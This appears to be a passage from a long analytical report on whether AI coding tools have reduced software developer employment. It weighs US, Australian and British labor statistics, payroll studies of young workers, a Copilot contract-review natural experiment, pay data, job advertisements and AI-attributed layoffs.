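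| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |

Crane and Soto found that employment in these industries is now about what its earlier growth would predict, which suggests that the stall was largely a correction. Their method removes the effect of interest rates and over-hiring if companies cut all kinds of staff equally, but not if they cut engineers on speculative new products before other staff, such as accountants.

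A tax change also took effect in 2022, requiring US companies to deduct the cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Suppose a company earned $1 million and paid it all to developers. Under the old rule, it had no taxable profit. If it could deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it would owe $168,000, the 21 percent corporate tax on the remaining $800,000. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the rule cut research spending and another, with a broader sample and a longer period, that found no fall in companies' internal research. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. If the rule had been a major cause, coding jobs should have begun to recover after that, but Crane and Soto's data end only a few months later.

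All three explanations apply most strongly to technology companies, and Crane and Soto's best evidence against them is the slowdown in other industries. In industries where coders make up less than a tenth of the workforce, the slowdown was 3.0 points a year, almost as large as the 3.6 points in coding-heavy industries. Banks and cosmetics makers had less pandemic growth to reverse, yet their employment of coders also fell behind their employment of other workers.

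Offshoring is harder to rule out. Crane and Soto's historical cases also include data entry, where from the 1990s the number of US workers did not keep up with the growth of the industries that employed them, possibly because companies moved the work abroad. Sending coding work to India would produce the same pattern in the data as automating it. Neither Bessen nor Crane and Soto estimate how many coding jobs have moved abroad.

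Narayanan and Kapoor add that the study can't capture self-employment, so some of the missing coders may be running their own businesses. About one coder in eleven would have had to leave to start a business to explain the whole shortfall. The household survey includes self-employed people, so it should still count freelancers who describe their work as programming. But it would miss an engineer who founded a company and now lists "chief executive" as their occupation.

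Hiring by AI companies has offset little of the slowdown in coder employment. Crane and Soto estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ fewer than 15,000 people, many of whom don't code. Even six times that number, to allow for AI teams at other companies, would be less than 2 percent of US coders.

### Official figures to late 2026

The official count that relies mainly on employers' reports has grown much more slowly than Bessen's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for 2025 is 1.4 percent above the 1,693,800 developers that O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives for 2024. Employers' reports are probably more accurate because the sample is larger and firms classify the jobs themselves. But the published estimates average three years of surveys, so they are slow to show recent changes.

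Employment in computer systems design, the industry that employs the most developers, fell 5 percent from a peak of 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million by September 2026, according to Pallás. The industry is still larger than before the pandemic, and more than half of its workers aren't coders. Since ChatGPT's release, coding jobs have grown only outside the coding-heavy industries, by about 2 percent a year.

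The rest of the labor market has been weak too. US employers added 885,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, growth of about half a percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*). They then cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The unemployment rate was 4 percent. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, sees a general softening of the labor market rather than AI-driven job losses, and notes that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing.

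The government projects that the number of software developers will grow by 10 percent, or 174,700 jobs, from 2025 to 2035. Its previous projection, for 2024 to 2034, was 16 percent, or 267,600 jobs. The new rate is still almost three times the projected rate for all occupations.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that productivity will keep rising at its historical pace, because the agency has no data on how much AI will add in each industry. The new projection is therefore not a forecast of AI's effect. The agency warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past, so someone who expects AI agents to keep improving quickly has little reason to rely on the 10 percent figure, whether they expect more jobs or fewer.

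### Australia and Britain

Australian companies had the same AI tools as American ones but not the US tax rule, so Australia helps separate the effects of AI from purely American causes. Australian employment in software development grew by 25 percent between November 2022 and February 2026, to about 199,000 people, according to Information Age's *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026). Technology-related jobs overall fell for three consecutive quarters during 2024–25, then recovered. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) counted 999,053 of them in February 2026, 4.4 percent more than a year earlier, while total Australian employment grew by 1.6 percent.

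Employment of Australian developers grew by 25 percent, so large job losses from AI seem unlikely, but it might have grown more without AI. In *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), Australia's employment department (DEWR) estimated AI's effect on employment across the whole economy by comparing 355 occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. Employment grew by 5.6 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5 percent in the least exposed fifth. In February 2026, an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average had about 2 percent fewer workers than its earlier trend implied.

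That estimate is no longer statistically significant with two other measures of AI exposure, or when DEWR leaves the pandemic out of the earlier trend. The most exposed occupations include filing clerks and telemarketers, and this kind of routine office work was already declining. Developer employment grew much faster than either group's.

An Information Age article by the head of an Australian AI adoption centre notes that growth in total developer employment can hide the greater difficulty beginners face in starting their careers. That seems to have happened in the United States, where employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by almost 20 percent from its peak.

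British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* reports that employment of programmers and software developers in Britain is above its 2004–2019 trend but below the peak it reached just after ChatGPT came out. The think tank also found that occupations highly exposed to AI tend to suit remote work, which makes it harder to separate the effects of AI from those of remote working. Remote jobs are probably also easier to move abroad, so offshoring could reduce employment in the same occupations.

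## Payroll and hiring records: which developers firms hire less

Payroll records covering millions of workers show that the number of very young developers has fallen steeply while the number of older ones has grown. National totals don't show this shift, and household surveys reach too few people to track small groups, such as developers in their early twenties, from month to month. Hiring records from large companies suggest that AI coding tools are part of the reason for the shift.

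### Young workers in the payroll records

ADP runs payrolls for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time staff. The researchers matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by AI exposure. The least exposed group includes freight handlers, cleaners and home health aides, while the most exposed includes accountants, customer service representatives and software developers.

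They found no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

The study's headline figure of 19 percent combines those two changes. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. If their number had grown as fast as that of their less exposed peers, there would have been 110. The shortfall of 21 is 19 percent of 110. Almost half of the shortfall comes from growth among the less exposed peers, so the number of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 11 percent, not 19. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

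The first version of the study, published in August 2025, reported a gap of 13 percent, but it used a different method that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. By the new measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in a year.

The gap comes from weaker hiring. Hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 at every age. Young people in highly exposed jobs are not leaving faster than before, and their departures have slowed no less than those of young people in the least exposed jobs. The 22-to-25 age group also loses about a quarter of its members each year as they turn 26, so it shrinks quickly when firms stop replacing them.

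### Software developers by age

Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell almost 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, according to MarketingProfs' summary of the first version of the study. In July 2026, a dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly still showed a large decline for this group, along with modest declines for the next-youngest developers and growth for older ones.

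This is compatible with a record number of developers overall. If a tenth of developers are 22 to 25, a 20 percent fall in that group reduces the total by 2 percent, and growth of just over 2 percent among everyone else makes up for it.

The gap for young workers extends beyond developers. It hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, so explanations that apply only to technology, such as the 2022 tax change or the industry's over-hiring during the pandemic, can't account for the gap as a whole. They could still explain part of the fall among developers.

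### Interest rates, timing and the comparison group

Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, lists the objections to the first version. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, and others blamed over-hiring, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Slok, the Apollo economist, sees beginners' difficulties as part of a labor market in which firms hire and fire little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It covers a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018.

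| Adjustment | Gap in growth, ages 22–25 (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | 4 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | 4 |
| Remote work | −15 | 5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 | 5 |
| All three | −8 | 6 |

Interest rates make no difference in this test, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

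The objection about the comparison group is more serious. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation are graduates, so comparing developers with cleaners and freight handlers also compares graduates with non-graduates. Anything that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. Adjusting for education halves the gap. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and it differed little between more and less exposed jobs. Other graduates are a more natural comparison for developers, so the evidence that AI caused the decline is weaker than the headline result suggests.

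Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may have its effect through education, since language models are best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect they want to measure. They treat the two estimates, 18 and 9 points, as the ends of a range.

The timing also complicates the AI explanation, because employment of young workers in exposed occupations was falling relative to the least exposed occupations before ChatGPT came out. It had risen by about 13 points on this measure from 2018–19 to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022, the fall had undone the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction would have stopped there, whereas the decline continued for another 17 points. But their February 2026 update found that, with the fullest set of adjustments,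 the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford dashboard attributes the earlier part of the decline mainly to causes other than AI.

ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and following the same firms throughout leaves out start-ups. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey. The gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points, in professional services, information and finance, the sectors that employ most developers. The two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration.

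The evidence from one check has weakened since the first version. The check compares workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of firms that cut back on everyone. After the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth, which includes software developers, shrank by more than half under the original sample rules, to about 5 percent. That estimate could now be due to chance. Under looser rules it is about 7 percent and statistically significant.

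Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. They are right to be cautious, especially about developers. The records show convincingly that firms employ fewer very young developers, but comparing occupations can't separate AI's effect from the effects of other differences between software and other work.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

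A better test would compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that hadn't yet. ADP keeps its clients anonymous, so researchers can't match its records to data on which clients use AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses such data for one tool, GitHub Copilot. It links GitHub's licence records for 5,414 companies to career histories that the data firm Revelio Labs compiles largely from LinkedIn profiles. The companies employ 45 million people worldwide and 38 percent of US programmers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

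Simply comparing companies that adopted Copilot with those that didn't is misleading, because the eventual adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021 and then slowed sharply. Compared with non-adopters, their hiring of technical staff fell by 10 percent after ChatGPT's release, which makes AI look harmful to jobs, but their technical workforce was 7 percent larger, which makes it look beneficial. Both results mostly reflect the 2021 hiring boom.

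Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. In a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers must approve a new tool before developers can install it, and getting them all together takes effort. The companies in the study already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, and those people already met on a fixed schedule to review the contract. GitHub began selling Copilot to companies in January 2023. A company whose review fell in February could easily consider Copilot ten months before one whose review fell in December, and neither had chosen its date with Copilot in mind.

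The reviews increased adoption. Before its review, a company without Copilot had about a 4 percent chance of adopting it in any given month, and that chance jumped in the month of the review. A year after their reviews, companies were 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs. Companies reviewed early tended to be larger than those reviewed late but were otherwise similar.

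### From 7.6 percent to 29 percent

Twelve months after a review, companies hired 7.6 percent fewer technical staff per month than companies that had not yet had theirs. Technical staff here means software engineers and seven related groups, such as data, security and quality-assurance engineers.

Only about 19 in every 100 reviewed companies had Copilot because of the review. The others would have bought it anyway or still hadn't bought it a year later. The same reasoning applies as in the Microsoft experiment, where many developers ignored the offer of Copilot, so Raymond and Dillon attribute the whole fall to those 19:

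1. They express the fall as a change in the logarithm of hiring, because percentage changes this large don't divide neatly. A fall of 7.6 percent is a change of −0.079.
2. They divide by the extra share of companies that adopted, 0.193, which gives about −0.41.
3. They convert back to a percentage. Since e^(−0.41) is about 0.66, hiring at those companies fell by about 34 percent.

The published 29 percent fall comes from repeating the calculation with hiring totaled by quarter, which gives a change of −0.34 in the logarithm. Raymond and Dillon prefer quarters for their detailed results because many companies hire nobody in a particular role in a given month. The average company hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot. A 7.6 percent fall would reduce that to 51, and a 29 percent fall would reduce it to 39.

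The 7.6 percent fall is statistically significant, but the confidence interval around the 29 percent estimate runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. The study is therefore much better evidence that hiring fell than of how much it fell.

The calculation fails if reviews affect hiring in some other way, for instance because companies set their budgets at the same time. Raymond and Dillon found no change in hiring after reviews that took place before Copilot was on sale. Companies also kept hiring accountants after a review, which makes a general freeze on office jobs unlikely. Technical hiring began to fall about five months after the review, when companies would have been rolling out Copilot. A budget cut would probably have reduced hiring sooner. Allowing for different trends by company size or industry barely changed the result.

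### Which jobs went unfilled

Companies slowed hiring without pushing people out. Departures of technical staff were 2.9 percent higher a year after a review, but this difference could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12 percent. The number of technical staff was 1.6 percent lower, which could also be due to chance.

This is what you would expect from a modest fall in hiring. The average company had 823 technical staff and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6 percent drop in hiring means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2 percent of the technical workforce. Raymond and Dillon estimate that the gap would take about two years to become large enough to detect.

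To find out which jobs companies had stopped filling, Raymond and Dillon collected descriptions of technical jobs that people had started before Copilot's launch. They used a language model to estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing and debugging code. The average was 47 percent for software engineers, 33 percent for data engineers, 15 percent for security engineers and 5 percent for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware.

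Hiring fell in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Neither seniority nor the amount of coding predicted the fall on its own. Among companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent. Hiring of experienced software engineers fell by an estimated 15 percent or so, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change.

Some beginners seem to have found other ways into technical work. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cuts the share of junior technical hires going into the four roles with the most coding from 72 percent to 52 percent. They also estimate that adoption increases junior hiring in each of the other four roles, but these estimates are imprecise. The junior group is broader than new graduates. It includes interns and trainees, but its software engineers had finished their bachelor's degrees nearly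 five years earlier on average.

Total hiring of experienced software engineers held up, but the mix of people hired changed. After a review, new hires were on average 1.3 more years past their bachelor's degree, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Companies hired about 13 percent fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of internal moves into these jobs didn't clearly change. Experienced engineers looking for a new employer may therefore have found the market harder.

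The study also provides evidence on whether companies moved coding work abroad, which the national statistics don't settle. Its best estimate is that four quarters after a review, technical hiring had fallen by 6 percent in India and 3 percent in companies' home countries, which gives no sign of a shift to India. But the estimate for India is so imprecise that hiring there could have fallen or risen by a third, so the study can't rule out a shift.

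### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Technical hiring at these companies fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Copilot can't explain the whole decline, even though its estimated effect is also 29 percent. Hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before companies could buy the tool, and many companies hadn't bought it by 2024.

| Assumption about Copilot's effect | Share of the slump it explains |
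|---|---|
| Every company's hiring fell only by the average effect of a review | 10% |
| Only companies that adopted because of a review cut hiring by the larger estimate | 19% |
| Every company that adopted cut hiring by the larger estimate | 51% |

At least half of the slump therefore had other causes, such as interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom, the tax change or forms of AI other than Copilot. Raymond and Dillon argue that studies comparing occupations by AI exposure risk attributing the effects of the non-AI causes to AI.

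The payroll study and the Copilot study nevertheless support each other. Both find that firms adjusted by hiring fewer people at the start of their careers, with no rise in departures. The timing is also similar. Most of the companies had their reviews in 2023 and hiring fell five to twelve months later, which places much of the effect in 2024. The payroll gap becomes statistically significant in the same year, after the fullest adjustments.

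The Copilot study covers one tool, which mainly suggested code and answered questions between 2023 and mid-2025. The data end in June 2025, just as coding agents were spreading. An agent that can finish a whole task might replace more junior work, or start to replace experienced engineers too. The companies in the study are also unusually old and large, with an average age of 47 years and an average of more than 8,000 employees. A smaller or younger company might respond to cheaper code by taking on more projects and hiring more engineers.

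The study also doesn't measure the effect on the whole economy. Junior engineers whom these companies turned away may have found jobs at smaller firms, in which case total employment fell by less. Or companies with Copilot may have taken business from competitors, which then hired fewer people too. Managers may also have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, and some of the jobs could come back if AI falls short of those expectations.

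### Why the people who gain most are hired less

In the Copilot experiments at Microsoft, recently hired developers seemed to gain more than longer-serving colleagues. If AI helps beginners most, companies may want to hire more of them, but each company also needs fewer beginners to do the same work.

Raymond and Dillon describe this with a simple identity:

workers needed in a group = total work × the group's share of the work / output per worker

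Suppose a company has 100 software tasks a week. Ten juniors complete four each, and ten seniors complete six each. AI then raises juniors' output by 30 percent, to 5.2 tasks, and seniors' output by 10 percent, to 6.6. Cheaper software also leads the company to take on 10 percent more work. If juniors still do 40 percent of the work, the company needs 8.5 juniors for their 44 tasks and still needs ten seniors for the other 66. Junior jobs decline in this example because AI raised juniors' output more than seniors'.

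The company could give juniors more of the work, since they are better value than before. All ten juniors would keep their jobs if they did 52 of the 110 tasks. But seniors could instead use AI to do ten of the tasks they would have handed to juniors, and the company would then need only 6.5 juniors and 11.5 seniors.

The hiring records fit the second case better, though they don't show how companies divided the work. Raymond and Dillon suggest that much of a junior engineer's job consists of separate coding tasks that someone else can describe and check. Those are also the easiest tasks to give to a tool. Senior engineers' coding is hard to separate from designing the system, knowing the business and being responsible for the result. A senior engineer with Copilot may find it quicker to do a small task alone than to explain it to a junior colleague and review the answer.

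Autor and Thompson's theory allowed for more junior engineers at lower pay. But the number of junior engineers at these large companies fell, which suggests employers did not want more people to do the simpler coding.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a related explanation. AI should compete most with recent graduates, because they know mainly what people can write down and teach, and less of what people learn through practice. In the paper's data, young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on written knowledge. That pattern is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, so the same doubt applies to it as to the 19 percent figure.

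They found a firmer pattern when they used Anthropic's data on whether people hand whole tasks to its Claude models or work through them with the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's share of handed-over work. The share of collaborative use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment. If this holds for software, the move from autocomplete to agents is a bad sign for beginners, because agents are designed to take on whole tasks.

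The experiments also measured people whom a company had already hired and trained. A company deciding whether to hire a beginner has to account for months of supervision by senior engineers. If AI makes senior engineers' time more valuable, training a beginner becomes more expensive, even though the beginner learns to produce code sooner.

### The later supply of experienced engineers

If firms train fewer beginners, the resulting shortage of experienced engineers could take years to appear. Suppose 100 beginners enter the profession every year, become experienced after five years, and work for another 30. There are then 3,000 experienced engineers at any time. If firms hire 40 percent fewer beginners for five years and then return to normal, the number of experienced engineers doesn't change during those five years, falls to 2,800 over the next five, and stays about 7 percent below normal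 for some 25 years.

If the slump lasted 20 years instead, the shortfall would reach 27 percent. Companies could offset the limited damage from a brief slump if AI made each experienced engineer 7 or 8 percent more productive. The damage from a long slump is hard to repair, because a new engineer needs several years of study and several more of work to become experienced. Petroleum engineering shows that students respond to better pay, but those students needed only a degree to qualify as engineers in the job market.

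A single company has little reason to prevent such a shortage. A company that pays to train a beginner may lose them to a competitor, and it can hope to hire engineers trained elsewhere. If every company reasons this way, too few beginners get trained. Raymond and Dillon expect that companies might hire more juniors again if a shortage of senior engineers appeared, but by then they would have trained too few beginners for several years.

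Their data contain one reason for companies to act sooner. After adopting Copilot, companies hired fewer experienced software engineers from outside but kept filling such jobs from within, which suggests that they value people who already know their systems. If they hire fewer junior engineers now, they will have fewer of these people to promote later. But so far, the companies don't seem to have protected their own trainees. Internal moves into junior software jobs, which include former interns taking permanent posts, fell by about as much as outside hiring did, although the fall in internal moves could be due to chance.

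These calculations probably overstate the danger for the profession as a whole. The 40 percent fall applies to companies that adopted Copilot because of a contract review, and nobody knows how many of the people they didn't hire are learning the trade elsewhere. But the two experiments on skills suggest that beginners who do get jobs may learn less if AI writes their code.

Whether companies later run short of engineers depends largely on what AI agents can do by then. If agents can design systems and check their own work in ten years, companies won't need the engineers they failed to train, and the people harmed will mainly be those who never got a first job.

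## Pay, vacancies and employers' own accounts

Large companies have been hiring fewer junior engineers and choosing senior ones with more experience and education. According to official US figures, the typical developer's pay has grown more slowly than prices since 2022, whereas experienced engineers' pay should have risen quickly if this shift had made them scarce.

### Developers' pay after inflation

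The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' pay figures for software developers in May 2022 and May 2025. The 2025 figures are as republished by Wagedex, a careers site. Consumer prices rose 10 percent between those dates, according to the official index as listed by the Idaho Department of Labor (2026).

| Developers' annual pay | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
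| Lowest-paid tenth earn less than | $71,280 | $82,460 | +16% | +5% |
| Lowest-paid quarter earn less than | $96,790 | $105,210 | +9% | −1% |
| Median | $127,260 | $135,980 | +7% | −3% |
| Best-paid quarter earn more than | $161,480 | $171,980 | +7% | −3% |
| Best-paid tenth earn more than | $198,100 | $214,670 | +8% | −1% |

In the previous year, developers' pay had risen slightly faster than prices. Their mean pay was $120,990 in May 2021, according to Staffing Industry Analysts' *Computer and information systems manager is highest paid STEM occupation*, and rose by 10 percent in the year to May 2022, while prices rose by 9 percent.

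The spread of pay hasn't widened overall. The threshold for the best-paid tenth was 2.8 times that for the lowest-paid tenth in 2022 and 2.6 times in 2025. The best-paid tenth moved only slightly further ahead of the median.

Pay at the bottom may have risen partly because firms hired fewer beginners, so the rise may not mean that beginners are doing well. If two of every hundred developers disappeared from the bottom of the scale this way, the threshold for the lowest-paid tenth would move up to the salary that used to rank about twelfth from the bottom in every hundred. That would raise the threshold by about $3,000, or 4 percent, without anyone getting a raise, assuming salaries are spread evenly between the two lowest thresholds in the table. This would explain about half of the difference between pay growth at the bottom and at the median.

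The official figures also leave out non-production bonuses, which can be a large part of senior engineers' pay at technology companies. Because the figures are averaged over three years, a recent jump in pay would be slow to appear in them.

Davis reports in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that average weekly pay in computer systems design has risen by 16.7 percent since fall 2022, compared with 7.5 percent across the country. Prices rose by about 9 percent from October 2022 to the end of 2025, so the industry's real gain was roughly 7 percent.

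Some of this gain in average pay must also come from the loss of beginners, since employment in the industry fell by 5 percent. But if an industry with 90 staff on $130,000 and ten beginners on $70,000 lost five of the beginners, its average pay would rise by only 2 percent. Most of the increase probably comes from raises, though more than half of the people in this industry aren't coders, and high earners affect an average more than a median.

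### Seniority and AI skills

The job site Indeed found that advertised pay in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by 46 percent between the start of 2021 and 2026, compared with 25 percent in the least exposed occupations, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026). Prices rose by 28 percent between January 2021 and May 2026. The most exposed occupations include IT support, marketing and finance as well as software development.

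The mix of jobs advertised changed greatly over the same period. Duprey (2026) reports in *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* that, in the most exposed occupations, entry-level jobs fell from 29 to 10 percent of advertisements and senior jobs rose from 22 to 47 percent. If pay stayed at $70,000 for entry-level jobs, $100,000 for mid-level jobs and $150,000 for senior jobs, this change alone would raise average advertised pay by 18 percent.

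Indeed tried to remove such effects. It estimated that after ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose 5.7 percent more in exposed jobs than in other jobs. When it compared the same job titles over time, the premium fell to 4.7 percent. When it also adjusted for seniority, the premium fell to 2.4 percent, which could be due to chance. More than half of the premium therefore seems to come from employers advertising more senior jobs.

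Pay in advertisements for senior jobs exposed to AI has risen by 45 percent since 2021, compared with 28 percent for other senior jobs. The gap is much smaller for entry-level jobs. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts this pattern if AI takes over the tasks that experts find easy, but Indeed calls the evidence only suggestive because most of the differences aren't statistically significant. Advertised pay for software jobs grew by 2.1 percent in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed's research arm (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), while prices rose by 2.7 percent.

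Davis also tested whether AI raises the value of experience, using data on how much more experienced workers earn than beginners in 205 occupations. In a typical occupation, where experienced workers earn 40 percent more, AI exposure had no clear relationship with pay growth. Where experience adds nothing to pay, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with annual pay growth about 0.3 percentage points lower. Where experience adds the most, it was associated with growth about 0.2 points higher. These results fit the idea that AI raises the value of experience, but they compare occupations, so they can't show whether the pay gap between senior and junior developers has widened.

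Employers also advertise higher pay for AI skills. *AI Skills Salary Premium*, by the careers company NextChapter, compares 13,222 US advertisements that ask for a specific AI skill with 19,423 that never mention AI. The median advertised pay is $195,000 in the first group and $133,000 in the second, a gap of 47 percent. The gap shrinks to 20 percent among jobs with the same function, level and industry. The advertisements cover many professions, and firms that ask for AI skills may pay more for other reasons.

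Existing employees may see little of this premium. In a 2026 Indeed survey, most employers said they pay more for new hires with AI skills, but more than half of the employees in AI-exposed jobs said their earnings had stagnated or fallen over the past year (People Matters, *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth*). If that is right, much of the premium goes to engineers who change jobs, and changing jobs has become harder as outside hiring has fallen.

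### Job advertisements since 2022

Job postings for software developers fell steeply after the hiring boom of 2022, then began to recover in 2025. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, US postings for developers in June 2026 were almost 15 percent higher than when Claude Code came out in February 2025, while total postings had fallen by 7 percent.

Software job advertisements are still 27.5 percent below their February 2020 level, so they must have been about 37 percent below it when the recovery began. They would have to rise another 38 percent to return to their pre-pandemic level.

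Senior jobs account for 71 percent of the increase in advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title account for 37 percent, and many jobs are in both groups. Advertisements for junior and middle-ranking jobs combined therefore also rose, but by much less. In April 2026, more than 47 percent of Indeed's software advertisements mentioned AI somewhere, according to Fortune (2026).

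Indeed notes that the recovery coincided with the spread of coding agents but doesn't claim that agents caused it. The restored US tax deduction for software development may have helped, but it can't fully explain the recovery, because software's share of job advertisements has also risen in most of the other large economies Indeed studied, though not in Germany or France.

Between May 2022 and May 2026, job advertisements fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the last year of that period they generally recovered most in those same occupations. This could mean that AI agents create more demand for such workers than autocomplete and chatbots did, or that the occupations where advertisements fell furthest had the most room to recover.

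### What an advertisement index measures

A job advertisement index tracks the number of open advertisements relative to a chosen date, which is set to 100, and adjusts for the time of year. It doesn't count hires. The number open depends on how many advertisements employers post each week and how long they leave them up. A company that posts ten a week and fills each job in four weeks has 40 open at a time. If it becomes pickier and takes five weeks, it has 50 open, a rise of 25 percent, although it hires no more people.

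*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that engineering vacancies have risen by 44 percent since January 2024, while hiring of engineers has fallen by 17 percent. There are now about 1.7 times as many open vacancies for each hire as there were then. Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter for people in the tech industry, concludes that good engineers have become harder to find. Companies may also have become more selective, or may be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

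The two figures also cover different places, since the vacancies are worldwide, at more than 9,000 technology companies, and the hires are only in the United States. Companies that moved engineering jobs abroad would produce the same gap.

Rachitsky's latest figures suggest that the recovery in engineering vacancies at technology companies has stalled. Vacancies grew by 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026, and there are now fewer than in March. Vacancies for product managers, who decide what a product should do, are at their highest in nearly four years. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that deciding what to build becomes more valuable when code costs little to produce.

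In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026), of the Federal Reserve Board, followed more than a million US firms from September 2023 to November 2025. Firms that had advertised a job requiring AI skills, which the study treated as AI adopters, went on to post slightly more jobs than other firms, but the effect was close to zero. The study counted all jobs together, so a firm that replaced ten advertisements for developers with ten for salespeople would show no change. Researchers at the Dallas Fed looked at the mix of jobs and found that established firms had posted fewer openings and moved away from AI-exposed occupations.

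### Engineers' share of new hires

*Are Software Engineers Being Replaced by AI?* (Neti, 2026) reports that software engineers' share of new hires rose from 19.3 percent at the end of 2023 to 22.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The data cover more than 8,600 companies in the database of Pave, which sells pay data to employers. Neti, who works for Pave, sees a possible Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total demand for it.

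Engineers' rising share of hiring in Pave's data doesn't show that companies hired more engineers. If total hiring at these companies fell by more than about 15 percent over the same period, they hired fewer. National data suggest that they did. According to Rachitsky, US companies' hiring of software engineers has fallen every year since its 2022 peak of 239,000, to about 113,000 in the year to April 2026. Pave's data do show that hiring of engineers has held up better than hiring of other staff. In the same data, the share of engineers in entry-level and junior grades fell from 19.2 to 13.9 percent.

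Some beginners are finding work that data from technology companies would miss. The Associated Press calculated an unemployment rate of about 7.1 percent for recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering, which is partly a result of so many students enrolling during the boom. In the Associated Press's *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026), universities report that most graduates get jobs, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI. One graduate sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI there. Rutt suggested watching for this kind of hiring, in industries that never had much custom software, as a sign of unmet demand. So far the evidence is a few stories and the impressions of universities, which have an interest in sounding hopeful.

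### Freelance work

AI should affect freelance marketplaces before it affects payrolls, since a client can stop ordering without dismissing anyone. But the recent declines at Fiverr and Upwork are weak evidence about developers, because both sites also sell writing, design and many other services.

Toptal, a freelance network that includes many developers, says that clients now prefer expertise to junior staff (*Experienced job seekers have an edge in today's AI-driven job market*, republished by the Seattle station KIRO 7, 2026). This matches the hiring records, but Toptal makes its money by supplying experienced people, so its account adds little. The number and price of software jobs on a freelance site, separated by job size, would be better evidence. If clients are building small tools themselves, small jobs should disappear first.

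### Layoffs blamed on AI

US employers cited AI as a reason for 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22 percent of the total, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. Tech Times UK reported these figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The count covers every occupation and relies on the reasons companies give. It averaged about 16,000 a month from January to July, then fell to 3,462 in August. Such a sharp drop in one month means the count probably depends heavily on a few large announcements.

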